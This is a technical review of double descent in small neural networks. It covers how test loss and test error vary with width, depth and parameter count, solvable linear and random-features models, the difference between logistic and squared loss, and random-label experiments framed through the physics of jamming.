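# Double descent in small neural networks: how width and depth change test loss on synthetic classification tasks

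## Test loss, test error, network size and the small tasks used

Double descent is a pattern in how trained models perform as they get larger. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training sets these numbers so that the network reproduces the labels on a set of examples. If an experimenter trains networks of increasing size on the same examples and plots how badly each one does on new examples against its size, the curve can fall, rise to a peak, and fall again. The peak is usually near the size at which a network first fits all of its training examples.

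Classical statistics predicts only the first fall and the climb, a U-shaped curve. This prediction comes from splitting prediction error into bias and variance. If the same kind of model is trained many times, each time on a fresh random sample of examples, bias is the error left in the average of all the models' predictions. It is high when the model is too simple for the task. Variance is the scatter of the individual predictions around that average, and it is high when the model is flexible enough to fit accidents of its sample. A larger model has less bias and more variance, so the best size should be somewhere in the middle. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, contrast this expectation with everyday practice, in which engineers train very large networks until they fit the training data almost perfectly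 and still get good predictions. The split into bias and variance is still valid, but it is wrong to assume that, past some size, growing variance always outweighs any further gain.

Double descent can occur without a neural network. In *Double Descent*, Trefethen (2026) samples a smooth step-shaped function at 51 evenly spaced points and fits polynomials of increasing degree. The largest error between the points falls at first, then rises to more than ten million at degree 50, where the polynomial has 51 coefficients and passes exactly through all 51 points. Beyond that degree, infinitely many polynomials pass through the points. The software returns approximately the minimum-norm solution, the one whose coefficients have the smallest sum of squares, and the error falls again up to about degree 58. The fit at high degree is still not very close, so a second descent does not guarantee a good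 model.

Researchers observed the peak long before it was called "double descent". *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces it to 1989, when Vallet and colleagues found it on artificial data in classifiers that used minimum-norm linear regression. They plotted it against the number of training examples, and in 2000 Duin plotted similar peaks on real data against the number of input features. The review *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) gives the older term, "peaking", and distinguishes peaks that appear as model size grows from those that appear as training examples are added or as training continues. *What causes the test error?* (2020) recounts that some work on neural networks in the 1990s attributed the peak to optimization. Belkin and colleagues introduced the name "double descent" in a paper first circulated in 2018, which extended the pattern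 to random forests and to networks with one hidden layer. Wilson's *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) reproduces it with a linear model and argues that it is not unique to neural networks.

### A fully connected classifier and its training

Most of the small experiments use a fully connected classifier. Each neuron in the first hidden layer multiplies each of the d input numbers by a weight, adds up the results, and adds a parameter called a bias (distinct from statistical bias). It then passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function, usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Each later hidden layer does the same with the outputs of the layer before it. An output neuron then computes a final weighted sum, f. In a two-class task with labels y = +1 and y = −1, the sign of f gives the predicted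 class and its size acts as a measure of confidence. A task with K classes normally needs K outputs, and the predicted class is the one with the largest output.

Width, h, is the number of neurons in each hidden layer, and depth, L, is the number of hidden layers. Some papers count layers of weights instead, so their "two-layer network" has L = 1.

Training starts from random parameters and repeats one small step many times. At each step the computer works out the gradient of the training loss, meaning how much the average penalty on the training examples would change if each parameter moved slightly. It then moves all the parameters a little way downhill:

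new parameters = old parameters − η × gradient

The number η is the learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent estimates the gradient from a random batch of examples at each step. Adam, a popular variant, adapts the step size separately for each parameter. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

### Three losses, and why loss can rise while error does not

The penalty itself can take several forms. For a two-class task the three that matter are:

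- Squared loss, (f − y)². It is zero only when the output equals the label, so an output of 3 on an example with label +1 costs 4, even though the classification is right.
- Cross-entropy, log(1 + e^(−yf)). It shrinks as the network grows more confident in the right answer but never reaches zero.
- Hinge loss, ½ max(0, ε − yf)². It is exactly zero once the output is on the right side by a margin ε. Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2019), in *The jamming transition as a paradigm to understand the loss landscape*, use ε = ½, while Spigler, Geiger and colleagues (2019), in *A jamming transition from under- to over-parametrization affects generalization in deep learning*, use ε = 1. Many textbooks leave out the square.

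Test loss is the average of one of these penalties over unseen examples. Test error is the fraction of unseen examples that the network gets wrong. Two networks can have the same test error but different test losses, as three test examples show. All three have the true label +1, and the second network's outputs are four times the first's.

| Example | Output, first network | Cross-entropy | Output, second network | Cross-entropy |
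|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.13 | 8 | 0.0003 |
| B | 1 | 0.31 | 4 | 0.02 |
| C | −0.5 | 0.97 | −2 | 2.13 |
| Average | | 0.47 | | 0.72 |

Both networks get C wrong and the other two right, so each has a test error of one third. The test loss rises by half from the first network to the second, almost entirely because the second is more confident in its one mistake. The average squared loss rises from 1.08 to 22.3, because squared loss also penalizes correct answers that overshoot the target.

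Ordinary training scales up the weights in this way by itself. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved that when a flat boundary can separate the data, gradient descent on cross-entropy makes a linear classifier's weights grow without limit, roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps, while their direction settles on the boundary with the widest margin. The loss on any test example on the wrong side of that boundary therefore keeps growing. For their synthetic example of sixteen points in a plane, they plot the size of the weights, the training loss, and the gaps in angle and margin between the current boundary and the widest-margin one, but not the loss on unseen data. They do report that loss for a larger experiment, a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 images. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the network's loss on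 held-out images rose from 0.52 to 1.18, while its error on them fell from 12.4% to 8.9%.

A peak in cross-entropy does not necessarily mean a peak in classification error. Two experiments that plot different quantities may show peaks of different heights, or only one may show a peak, without contradicting each other. Belkin and colleagues trained with squared loss and reported both squared loss and classification error, which avoids the problem.

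### Counting parameters

For d inputs, L hidden layers of width h and one output, the parameter count is

N = (d + 1)h + (L − 1)h(h + 1) + (h + 1)

The first term covers the first hidden layer, where each of h neurons has d weights and a bias. Each further hidden layer has h neurons with h weights and a bias apiece, and there are L − 1 such layers. The output neuron accounts for the rest. With K outputs the last term becomes (h + 1)K. For ten inputs and one output the formula gives:

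| Depth L | N at width 20 | N at width 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 241 | 481 |
| 2 | 661 | 2,121 |
| 3 | 1,081 | 3,761 |

The parameter count N grows linearly with depth, and at width 20 each extra hidden layer adds 420 parameters. N grows quadratically with width once there are two or more hidden layers, so doubling the width roughly doubles N at L = 1 but more than triples it at L = 2. Adding a layer at fixed width changes both depth and N, so an experimenter cannot tell which one changed the test loss. Holding N fixed gives a fairer comparison. For example, a single hidden layer of 55 neurons has exactly 661 parameters, the same as two layers of 20.

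N slightly overstates the number of independent parameters in a ReLU network. Doubling a hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged, so one parameter per hidden neuron is redundant. Spigler and colleagues measured this and found no other redundancy in well-initialized networks of constant width. The 661-parameter network above has 40 hidden neurons, so it would have 621 independent parameters.

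### What counts as fitting the training data

The interpolation threshold is the smallest network size at which a given training procedure fits all the training data. Networks larger than this are overparameterized. "Fits" can mean at least three things, and papers do not always distinguish between them.

Fitting the training set can mean reaching zero training error, with every training example classified correctly. In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) require only that training error be close to zero. They concede that they have no principled way to choose how close, and use a tolerance of 0.1. Under their definition, the threshold also depends on the whole training procedure. A network that fails to fit the data after a short run may fit it after a long one, so longer training can move the threshold to smaller networks.

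Zero training loss is a stricter requirement than zero training error. Under hinge loss with ε = ½, an example with yf = 0.2 is correctly classified but still has a loss of 0.045. Geiger and colleagues call such an example "unsatisfied" rather than misclassified. Under cross-entropy, the loss stays above zero at any finite weights, however large the network. In the CIFAR-10 run of Soudry and colleagues, training error had reached 0% by epoch 2,000, but training loss fell from 0.0001 to 0.00003 over the next 2,000 epochs. Experimenters who use cross-entropy therefore have to define the threshold by training error or by an arbitrary cut-off in the loss.

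Simple counting puts the threshold where N equals the number of constraints. Under squared loss, every output on every training example must hit a target value, so n examples and K outputs give n × K constraints. If a model is linear in its parameters, these equations generally have an exact solution once there are at least as many parameters as equations. For a neural network, the count is a rule of thumb, because the equations are nonlinear and gradient descent may miss a solution that exists. Spigler and colleagues warn against assuming that the threshold equals the number of training examples, although for random labels the two grow roughly in proportion.

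The claim that test loss peaks "at the interpolation threshold" can therefore mean three things. In the counting version, the peak's location can be predicted before training any network. To check whether the peak lines up with the threshold in the other two versions, the experimenter must first measure training error or training loss at every network size in the sweep.

### How the small tasks are built

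In the simplest task, Geiger and colleagues place input points at random on a sphere of radius √d in d dimensions and label each one +1 or −1 at random. Because there is no pattern to learn, no network can be expected to do better than 50% error on new examples. The task is therefore useless for studying test loss, but it isolates a network's ability to memorize.

A teacher network can generate labels that follow a rule. The experimenter fixes the teacher's weights, feeds it random inputs, and trains a second network, the student, on the teacher's outputs. The correct function is known exactly, and the experimenter can make it more complicated by enlarging the teacher. Spigler and colleagues identify a 2017 experiment of this type by Advani and Saxe, in which the student had one hidden layer and the teacher was similar, as the natural predecessor of their own work.

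In a Gaussian-cluster task, each class is a cloud of points normally distributed around its own centre. Moving the centres closer together makes the clouds overlap more, which raises the minimum error rate any classifier can achieve. For two equally common round clouds whose centres are two standard deviations apart, this minimum is about 16%. Any test error above it comes from the model or its training.

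MNIST-1D is the most elaborate of the four. Greydanus (2020), in *Scaling down Deep Learning*, designed it as a miniature of MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digit images. Each example starts from one of ten templates, one per digit, made of 12 hand-picked points. A program pads the template with 36 to 60 extra points, shifts it at random, rescales it, adds noise and a sloping line that mimics slanted handwriting, and samples it down to 40 numbers. The default set has 4,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples. A linear classifier gets 32% of the test examples right, a fully connected network about 68%, and a convolutional network 94%, so accuracy depends heavily on the choice of model. Greydanus and Kobak (2024), in *Scaling Down Deep Learning with MNIST-1D*, list double descent among the effects researchers can observe with it in minutes, often without a graphics processor.

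The width at which a network has as many parameters as constraints also depends on how the constraints are counted. On this task, a network with one hidden layer of width h and ten outputs has 51h + 10 parameters. If each output on each example is a constraint, there are 40,000 constraints, and the parameter count reaches that number at a width of 785. If each example is a single constraint, there are 4,000, and a width of 79 is enough.

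In all these tasks, the experimenter can change the number of inputs, the number of training examples or the difficulty of the rule while holding the rest fixed, and can generate as many test examples as the measurement needs. The most important control for double descent is label noise. Nakkiran and colleagues replace each training label, with probability p, with a randomly chosen wrong one, once before training starts. Other experimenters draw the replacement at random from all the classes, so it is sometimes correct. With ten classes, replacing 20% of the labels this way makes only 18% of all labels wrong.

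Test results also depend on whether the test labels have the same noise as the training labels. In a two-class task, a network with error e on clean labels has error p + (1 − 2p)e when a fraction p of the labels is flipped at random. At 15% noise, a clean error of 10% becomes 22%, and any peak in the error curve stays in the same position but shrinks by 30%. Test loss can't be converted this way, because the loss added by a flipped label depends on how confident the prediction was.

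## Solvable models: why test error peaks where fitting first becomes possible

For models that are linear in their parameters, mathematicians can find the interpolation threshold exactly by counting, and can calculate the position and height of the peak in test error. The simplest such model is linear regression, which has no hidden layer.

### Least squares with Gaussian inputs

The training set has n examples, each with p input features drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The label is a weighted sum of the features plus random noise of variance s. The model is also a weighted sum of the features, so it has p parameters, and training minimizes squared loss. When p is smaller than n, there is a single best set of weights, which generally misses the labels by a little. When p is larger than n, infinitely many sets of weights fit the labels exactly. Gradient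 descent starting from zero finds the minimum-norm solution, because every step adds a combination of the training inputs to the weights, and the minimum-norm solution is the only exact fit of that form.

Excess loss is the average squared gap between the model's output and the noise-free label on a new example. Part of it comes from fitting the noise in the training labels. If X is the n × p matrix whose rows are the training inputs, then below the threshold this noise, ε, shifts the fitted weights by (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀε. The average squared length of this shift is the noise variance s times the sum of the diagonal entries of (XᵀX)⁻¹. Because the features are independent with variance 1, this is also the excess loss that the noise causes.

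Each diagonal entry belongs to one feature. It equals 1/R, where R is the squared length of the part of that feature's column that the other p − 1 columns cannot reproduce. This leftover part lies in n − p + 1 dimensions, so R is a sum of n − p + 1 squared standard normal variables, and the average of 1/R is 1/(n − p − 1). Adding up the p entries gives

noise term = s p / (n − p − 1), for p < n − 1

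Above the threshold, examples and features swap roles. R is now the squared length of the part of one example's input that the other n − 1 inputs cannot reproduce, and it lies in p − n + 1 dimensions. There are n such entries, so

noise term = s n / (p − n − 1), for p > n + 1

With 100 examples and s = 1, the noise term rises from about 1.0 at p = 50 to 10 at p = 90 and 98 at p = 98. It then falls from about 100 at p = 102 to 11 at p = 110 and 1.0 at p = 200. At p = 99, 100 and 101, the average over training sets is infinite, although almost every individual set gives a finite value. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) derives the large-sample version, which depends only on the ratio p/n.

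Two training examples show what goes wrong at the threshold. Their inputs are (1, 1) and (1, 1.01), both true labels are 0, and noise changes the second label to 0.1. A linear model can fit these labels exactly only with weights of −10 and 10, so it outputs 10 on a new input (1, 2). If each example also has a third feature, equal to 1 for the first and −1 for the second, the minimum-norm solution fits the same labels with weights of about 0.025, 0.025 and −0.05.

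The general explanation uses the singular values of X, the factors by which X stretches weight vectors in different directions. Fitting noise along a direction means dividing it by that direction's singular value, so the noise term is s times the sum of 1/(singular value)² over the nonzero singular values. When p is far from n, the smallest nonzero singular value is roughly the difference between √n and √p. For n = 100, this is about 2.9 at p = 50 and 4.1 at p = 200. At p = 100, the smallest singular value is typically around 0.1, and this single direction adds about 100 to the sum. As p grows past the threshold, the examples point in increasingly distinct directions, so small weights are enough to fit them. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019) points out that the minimum-norm solution generally gets shorter as p grows, as if the model were becoming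 more regularized.

### Where the first descent comes from

The noise term rises up to the threshold. If the model already includes every feature that matters, nothing offsets this rise, so test error peaks without a first descent.

Above the threshold, the model also misses part of the true weights, because the n training inputs span only n of the p directions and the minimum-norm solution has no component in the rest. Zhao shows that if the true weights have squared length r², the model loses r²(1 − n/p) of it on average. With very many features, the model learns almost nothing, and its excess loss approaches r², the same as always predicting zero.

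For a first descent, small models have to miss part of the signal. The usual set-up, which *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) also uses, gives the task d features and lets the model use only p of them. According to *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models* (2026), Breiman and Freedman derived the loss for p up to n, in work that dates from 1983. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, analysed both sides of the threshold. Because the features are independent, the missing ones act exactly like extra label noise. If m is the sum of the squared true weights on the missing features, the excess loss is

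- below the threshold: m + (s + m) p / (n − p − 1)
- above the threshold: m + (r² − m)(1 − n/p) + (s + m) n / (p − n − 1)

Adding a feature reduces m, but below the threshold it also increases the factor that multiplies the noise. Whether test error rises or falls depends on how the signal is spread over the features. The table compares two cases with n = 100, s = 1, r² = 10 and d = 1,000. In the first, the model uses the most important features first, and every ten features added halve the missing signal. In the second, all 1,000 features matter equally.

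| Features used, p | Excess loss, important features first | Excess loss, equal features |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 50 | 1.7 | 20 |
| 90 | 10 | 110 |
| 102 | 101 | 1,007 |
| 200 | 6.0 | 18 |
| 1,000 | 9.1 | 9.1 |

When the important features come first, the loss descends twice. It reaches its minimum of about 1.6 near p = 47, while the second descent reaches only about 5.4, near p = 148, before the loss climbs again. When the features are equally important, there is no first descent, and the loss is lowest when the model uses all the features. Belkin, Hsu and Xu found this second pattern for features picked at random and contrasted it with "prescient" models, whose features are picked using advance knowledge of which ones matter. The loss peaks at p = n in both cases, so a peak there is weak evidence about whether a small or a large model is best.

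### Freezing the first layer

Linear regression is an awkward model of neural networks because each parameter corresponds to an input, so adding parameters also means adding inputs. A random-features network avoids this. It has one hidden layer, whose weights are random and frozen, so training changes only the output weights. The width h of this layer can vary while the number of inputs d stays fixed. Ignoring the output bias, the network has h trainable parameters, and its output is linear in them. The matrix X now holds the outputs of the h hidden neurons on the n examples, and it is square when h = n.

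Mei and Montanari (2020), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, derived the exact test loss of this network in the limit where h, n and d all grow in proportion. Their inputs are random points on a sphere. The labels are a linear function of the input, optionally with a random nonlinear function and noise added. Training minimizes squared loss plus a penalty λ on the squared output weights. The proof requires λ > 0, and they conjecture that letting λ shrink to zero gives the loss of the minimum-norm solution. In simulations with ReLU neurons, three examples per input dimension and λ = 10⁻⁸, the measured loss closely matched the formula.

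The loss peaks at h = n, as in linear regression, but here it does so even when the labels contain no noise, because the frozen neurons act as noisy features. When a ReLU neuron receives a standard normal total z, its output is 0.40 + 0.50z plus a leftover with a standard deviation of 0.30. Mei and Montanari show that replacing the leftovers with independent noise does not change the test loss in their limit. Near h = n, the network has to use large weights to fit even clean labels with these noisy features.

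Mei and Montanari describe this as a peak in both bias and variance, whereas in linear regression only the variance peaks. Their definition of bias averages over label noise alone and holds the training inputs and frozen weights fixed. Under the more common definition, which also averages over fresh training inputs, some of what they call bias would count as variance.

In all the cases Mei and Montanari plot, the test loss for any fixed penalty λ is lowest as the width goes to infinity. Above a critical signal-to-noise ratio, the best λ is vanishingly small, so the lowest loss belongs to an extremely wide network that fits the training labels almost perfectly. Below that ratio, the best network is still extremely wide but needs a positive penalty. Tuning the penalty at every width removes the peak. Very wide networks can do without a penalty because the leftovers from many neurons average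 out to something that acts like one, an effect Mei and Montanari call self-induced regularization.

In practice, a network may not need to be extremely wide to get most of the benefit of width. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2023) considers the case where h and n differ by a large factor. The test loss then depends mainly on the smaller of the two. Apart from the peak, it falls until h reaches roughly n and stays about the same once h is well above n.

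The lectures also include a linear regression in which large models do best. Its features are noisy mixtures of 20 hidden variables, and the labels depend only on those variables. The loss peaks at p = n and is lowest when p is far larger than n, because the hidden variables can be estimated more accurately from more noisy features. Unlike in the equal-features case above, new features repeat information about the same few variables instead of adding new ones. Many features of real data probably overlap in this way, so this example is a better guide to real data than one with independent features.

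### In classification, the threshold depends on the loss

Under cross-entropy, called logistic loss when there are two classes, a linear classifier can drive its training loss towards zero as soon as some flat boundary separates the two classes. This usually takes fewer parameters than driving squared loss to zero, which requires fitting n equations so that every output equals its target value.

By Cover's classical result, the probability that a boundary through the origin separates n randomly labeled points in p dimensions equals the probability that n − 1 fair coin tosses give fewer than p heads. With 100 examples, this is about 2% at p = 40, exactly 50% at p = 50 and about 98% at p = 60. For large samples, the probability rises abruptly from near 0 to near 1 at p = n/2, so memorizing random labels takes half as many parameters under logistic loss as under squared loss.

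Separation is easier if the labels follow a rule. *A model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification* (Deng, Kammoun and Thrampoulidis, 2020) calculates the threshold for Gaussian clusters and for labels drawn from a logistic model. The threshold value of p/n always lies between 0 and ½ and depends on the strength of the signal. Below it, gradient descent on logistic loss converges to the unique, finite maximum-likelihood weights, while above it the direction of the weights converges to the boundary with the widest margin. For squared loss on the same two kinds of data, *Analytic Study of Double Descent in Binary Classification* (Kini and Thrampoulidis, 2020) puts the threshold at p = n regardless of the signal. Test error there reaches 50%, which is no better than guessing.

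The formulas in the two papers allow a direct comparison. Take two round clusters whose centres are two standard deviations apart, so that the best possible error is about 16%. Suppose the first few features carry all of the signal and every feature after them is pure noise. The classes become separable at about p/n = 0.27. In the large-sample limit, the test errors are:

| p/n | Squared loss | Logistic loss |
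|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 23% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 28% |
| 0.9 | 41% | 30% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 30% |
| 1.1 | 42% | 30% |
| 2.0 | 34% | 32% |

In this example, test error peaks sharply under squared loss, but under logistic loss it only rises slowly once the training data become separable. A model can therefore cross its interpolation threshold without a peak in test error. Deng and colleagues attribute the second descent partly to gradient descent's bias toward wide margins and partly to the signal that extra features add. Here the extra features add no signal, and the bias toward wide margins alone does not produce a descent.

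When later features do carry signal, logistic loss shows double descent too. Deng and colleagues ran gradient descent on synthetic data, averaging over 500 repetitions. The test error followed their formulas and peaked at the separability threshold. If all features contribute equally, the lowest error is in the separable range at every signal strength they plot, but it can be below the threshold if the signal is concentrated strongly in the first features.

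Kini and Thrampoulidis compare the two losses on data where each extra feature adds less signal than the one before. For logistic-model data, the errors are almost the same before separability. For p > n, logistic loss is better in every case they plot. Its error also changes much less with model size, even around its own threshold, while the squared-loss error rises and falls sharply near p = n. Logistic loss reaches the lowest error when the signal is spread over more features, but squared loss does when the first features carry most of the signal.

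In their simulations with squared loss, the training error can reach zero before p = n, but test error still peaks at p = n, where the training loss reaches zero. An experimenter using squared loss who defines the threshold by training error would therefore place it too early and conclude that the peak comes after it.

More data can also make a fixed model worse, because a larger training set moves the threshold. In one example with squared loss, the model uses about half of the d available features. Its test error is lowest with d/5 training examples and highest with 3d/5, where the threshold is just above the model's size.

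The same difference between the losses appears when the hidden layer is frozen. Gerace, Loureiro and colleagues (2020), in *Generalisation error in learning with random features and the hidden manifold model*, studied a random-features classifier with three examples per input dimension and almost no penalty on the weights. Test error peaks where the width equals the number of examples under squared loss, and at the smaller width where the classes become separable under logistic loss. That width approaches Cover's n = 2p when there are far more input dimensions than examples, and is smaller when there are more examples per dimension. Logistic loss gives lower error except in a narrow range around its own peak, although with the best penalty its advantage for very wide networks is small, about 16% against 17%. They derived the formula with the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical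 physics, but simulations with only 200 input dimensions agree with it closely.

### Cross-entropy after the classes separate

The logistic-loss results above concern test error. Cross-entropy test loss behaves differently because the weight vector keeps growing above the threshold. Soudry and colleagues proved this growth, and after t steps the vector's length is eventually about log(t)/γ, where the margin γ is the largest distance a separating boundary can keep from the nearest training example. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) shows that the vector's direction converges at a rate of 1/log(t), even for large step sizes. This is slow, since halving the remaining gap requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million.

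Once the direction of the weights has settled, increasing their length changes the test loss but not the test error. On a misclassified example, cross-entropy is roughly the distance from the boundary multiplied by the length of the weights. In the two-cluster task at p/n = 1, the widest-margin boundary misclassifies 30% of new examples. With weights of length 1, the test loss is 0.57, better than the 0.69 from giving both classes even odds. The loss rises to 1.9 at length 10 and 3.8 at length 20. If training continued forever, the test loss would become infinite at every p above the threshold, so it would show no second descent.

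In practice, training stops after finitely many steps, so the test loss depends on the margin. Just above the threshold, the gap between the classes is barely wide enough for a boundary, so the margin is tiny and the weights grow fastest. In the two-cluster task, training for ten times as many steps eventually adds about 7.1 to the test loss at p/n = 0.3, 1.2 at p/n = 0.5, and 0.37 at p/n = 2. Below the threshold, the fitted weights have a finite length, which also grows without limit as p approaches the threshold. After a long but finite run, the test loss should therefore peak near separability and fall as the model grows. Over the same range, the test error rises from 27% to 32%.

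So the same trained classifiers, on the same data, can show double descent in test loss but not in test error. The height of the peak in test loss also depends on when training stopped, which makes a cross-entropy curve hard to interpret if the training length isn't stated.

### Fixed features and a single trained layer

All of these models train one layer of weights on fixed features. Zhao cautions that deep networks learn their own features, which the linear formulas cannot capture. The difference can be large, as Misiakiewicz and Montanari show: networks whose hidden weights barely move during training fail on some simple tasks, such as learning a function that depends on only one direction in the input space.

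Training the hidden layer also increases the number of trainable parameters. With ten inputs and 1,000 examples, the test error of a random-features network trained with squared loss peaks at a width of 1,000. A network of width h that trains all its weights has 12h + 1 parameters, so it should reach the threshold at a width of about 83, although the parameter count is only a rule of thumb for such a network.

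The models also can't show the effect of depth, because their number of layers is fixed. Later theorems cover networks with several frozen random layers, so depth can vary, but only the last layer is trained. When every layer is trained, experimenters have to measure the threshold, and it is simplest to start with random labels.

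## Random-label experiments: how many parameters a small network needs to fit its data

A network can fit random labels only by memorizing them. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), several standard image classifiers trained almost as easily on random labels as on the true ones. Those networks had more parameters than they needed to fit the data. Geiger and colleagues and Spigler and colleagues, largely the same team, looked for the smallest fully connected network that can memorize its training set.

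### Shrinking a network until it fails

The data are randomly labeled points on a sphere. For a given number of examples n and depth L, the team starts with a network wide enough to fit all n examples. They then train narrower and narrower networks of the same depth until one fails to fit the data within a fixed number of steps. The parameter count at that point is the measured interpolation threshold.

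They ran this search with two losses. With hinge loss, they set the number of inputs equal to the width, varied n from 500 to 60,000, and trained for two million steps of full-batch Adam. They stopped shrinking the network once the number of examples that missed the required margin exceeded a tenth of the number of parameters. With cross-entropy, they trained for a million steps of stochastic gradient descent and counted a network as failing if it misclassified any example.

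### Training examples as packed particles

Particles can fit in a box without touching if there are few of them. Above a critical density they can't, and the packing becomes rigid. Physicists call this jamming. In the usual model, each overlapping pair adds ½ × (overlap)² to the energy, so the energy is zero below the critical density and positive above it.

Hinge loss has the same form. Let Δ = ε − yf be the amount by which an example misses its margin. Each unsatisfied example adds ½Δ² to the loss, and satisfied examples add nothing. An unsatisfied example therefore corresponds to an overlapping pair of particles, a parameter to a particle coordinate, and n/N, the ratio of constraints to degrees of freedom, to the density.

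The comparison leads to a bound on the threshold. Suppose that training is stuck at a bad minimum, a point where the loss is positive but no small change to the parameters lowers it. Let U be the number of unsatisfied examples there. Differentiating ½Δ² twice gives the curvature that each of them contributes to the loss:

∇Δ ∇Δᵀ + Δ ∇²Δ

Here ∇Δ lists how fast Δ changes with each parameter, and ∇²Δ describes how those rates themselves change. The argument then runs as follows.

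1. The first term curves the loss upward, but only along a single direction in parameter space. All U unsatisfied examples together can curve it upward along at most U directions, which leaves at least N − U directions flat.
2. The second term can curve the loss either way. With random labels and ReLU neurons, it should curve the loss downward along about half of the N directions.
3. If the flat directions and the downward directions add up to more than N, they must overlap, and the network can escape along the overlap. A stable minimum therefore needs U ≥ N/2.
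4. ReLU networks relax this condition. The loss has a kink wherever a neuron's total is exactly zero on a training example, and a minimum can rest in a kink even if the curvature points downward on either side. Near the transition, the team counted between 0.21N and 0.25N such kinks. This lowers the requirement to roughly U ≥ N/4.
5. There are only n examples, so U can't exceed n. A bad minimum therefore needs n ≥ N/4.

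A ReLU network with more than four parameters per example has too few constraints to hold it in a bad minimum, so N ≤ 4n at the threshold, where N is the number of parameters and n is the number of examples. In networks with smooth tanh neurons, the team measured a downward fraction of about 0.43, which gives N ≤ 2.3n.

Jammed spheres differ from networks at the second step. For spheres, the second term is negative in every direction, so a jammed packing needs as many contacts as degrees of freedom. For ellipses, the term is negative in some directions and positive in others, so they can jam with fewer contacts. Geiger and colleagues therefore group neural networks with ellipses.

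The bound rests on a heuristic argument and has not been proved. The claim that half the directions curve downward relies on the symmetry that flipping the sign of every label and every output weight leaves the loss unchanged. Extending this to the whole training set is not rigorous, although the measured curvatures agree with it. The kink count was measured on the same kind of network rather than predicted. The argument also assumes that the second term is exactly zero in very few directions. This assumption fails if the same input appears with both labels, and then no network of any size can fit the data.

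It also assumes that training has reached a minimum. In the ReLU networks, the loss still curved downward along about 10% of the directions when training ended. Kinks in the loss may have kept the networks from descending further, or the runs may have been too short. The tanh networks support the assumption more clearly. In one with 2,232 parameters and 11,000 examples, the loss curved downward along only 11 directions after ten million steps, and along 6 after a hundred million.

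*Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) describes a proof by Nguyen that, for sufficiently overparameterized deep networks with piecewise-linear neurons such as ReLU, the parameter settings with a loss below any given level form one connected region. The loss landscape therefore has no isolated bad valleys. The proof doesn't establish how many parameters trained networks need to begin fitting their data.

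### Parameters that do nothing

The N in this argument counts only usable parameters, those that affect the output near the training points. In the team's networks, all parameters were usable except one redundant parameter per hidden neuron, but other networks can have far fewer usable parameters than total parameters.

In the extreme case, poor initialization can leave a network with only one usable parameter, whatever its size. This happens when the biases in one layer start so negative that all its neurons output zero. The network then produces the same output for every input and can get stuck at a high loss. Bottlenecks, layers much narrower than the rest, make this more likely. A single ReLU neuron that outputs zero on every training example also makes its own weights useless.

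The choice of nonlinear function also affects how well a network can fit its data. A network with ten inputs and three hidden layers of 40 neurons has 3,761 parameters. If its neurons were linear, its output would be a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, with only 11 adjustable numbers. If a network had one hidden layer and each hidden neuron squared its total input, the output would be a quadratic polynomial in ten variables. Such a polynomial has only 66 coefficients, so adding neurons would eventually stop improving the fit.

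### Where the threshold lies

To locate the transition precisely, the team used three fixed architectures with about 8,000 parameters each and varied the number of examples. They trained each network for ten million steps with hinge loss.

| Depth L | Width and number of inputs | Parameters N |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62 | 7,875 |
| 3 | 51 | 8,008 |
| 5 | 40 | 8,241 |

Training loss reached zero when n/N was below 2.8 and settled at a positive value when n/N was above 2.9. Runs between these values were still changing when they ended. Over this range, the number of unsatisfied examples per parameter, U/N, jumped from 0 to about 0.75. By the argument above, U/N must be at least 0.25, and it can't exceed 1 at the transition because every unsatisfied example there has Δ close to zero, which gives U equations in N unknowns.

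The jump is abrupt in the individual runs. With depth-3 networks, 37 runs satisfied every example and 74 left more than 0.4N examples unsatisfied. Another 14 left one to four unsatisfied, which Spigler and colleagues attribute to limited numerical precision. Only five runs ended with between four and 0.4N unsatisfied examples, and the team think they stopped those runs too early.

At the jump, about 6,000 of roughly 23,000 examples are unsatisfied, but the network still classifies nearly all of them correctly because they miss the margin by only a little. The number of misclassified examples rises slowly from zero as the loss grows, so defining the threshold by training error would place it at a slightly smaller network.

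The networks begin to fit random labels at N ≈ 0.35n. The bound of 4n guarantees that large networks can fit the data, but it is about eleven times higher than this threshold. An estimate of one parameter per example is also too high, by a factor of nearly three. These networks can fit about 2.85 randomly labeled examples per parameter, compared with two for a linear classifier.

Whether a network could fit random labels depended mainly on its parameter count, N. In the shrinking experiments, the threshold grew roughly in proportion to n, and changing the depth or the number of inputs barely moved it under either loss. Making a network deeper and narrower at the same N did not help it memorize more. Adding a layer at fixed width does bring a network closer to the threshold, because it adds parameters. When the labels follow a pattern, test error peaks at this same threshold.

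### Longer training moves the threshold

Under cross-entropy, the measured threshold depends on when training stops. In the team's short runs, the required number of parameters grew faster than n, and for large training sets no network fit the data in the time allowed. With longer runs, smaller networks could fit the data, and the threshold came closer to being proportional to n.

Cross-entropy loss never reaches zero, so training has no natural end. If the experimenter stops too soon, a network that would have fitted its last few examples with more training counts as a failure. Under hinge loss, a network that classifies every example correctly by the required margin has zero loss and zero gradient, so training stops by itself. A network that can't do this settles at a positive loss. This makes the transition between failing to fit the data and fitting it sharper, although training still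 slows down close to the transition.

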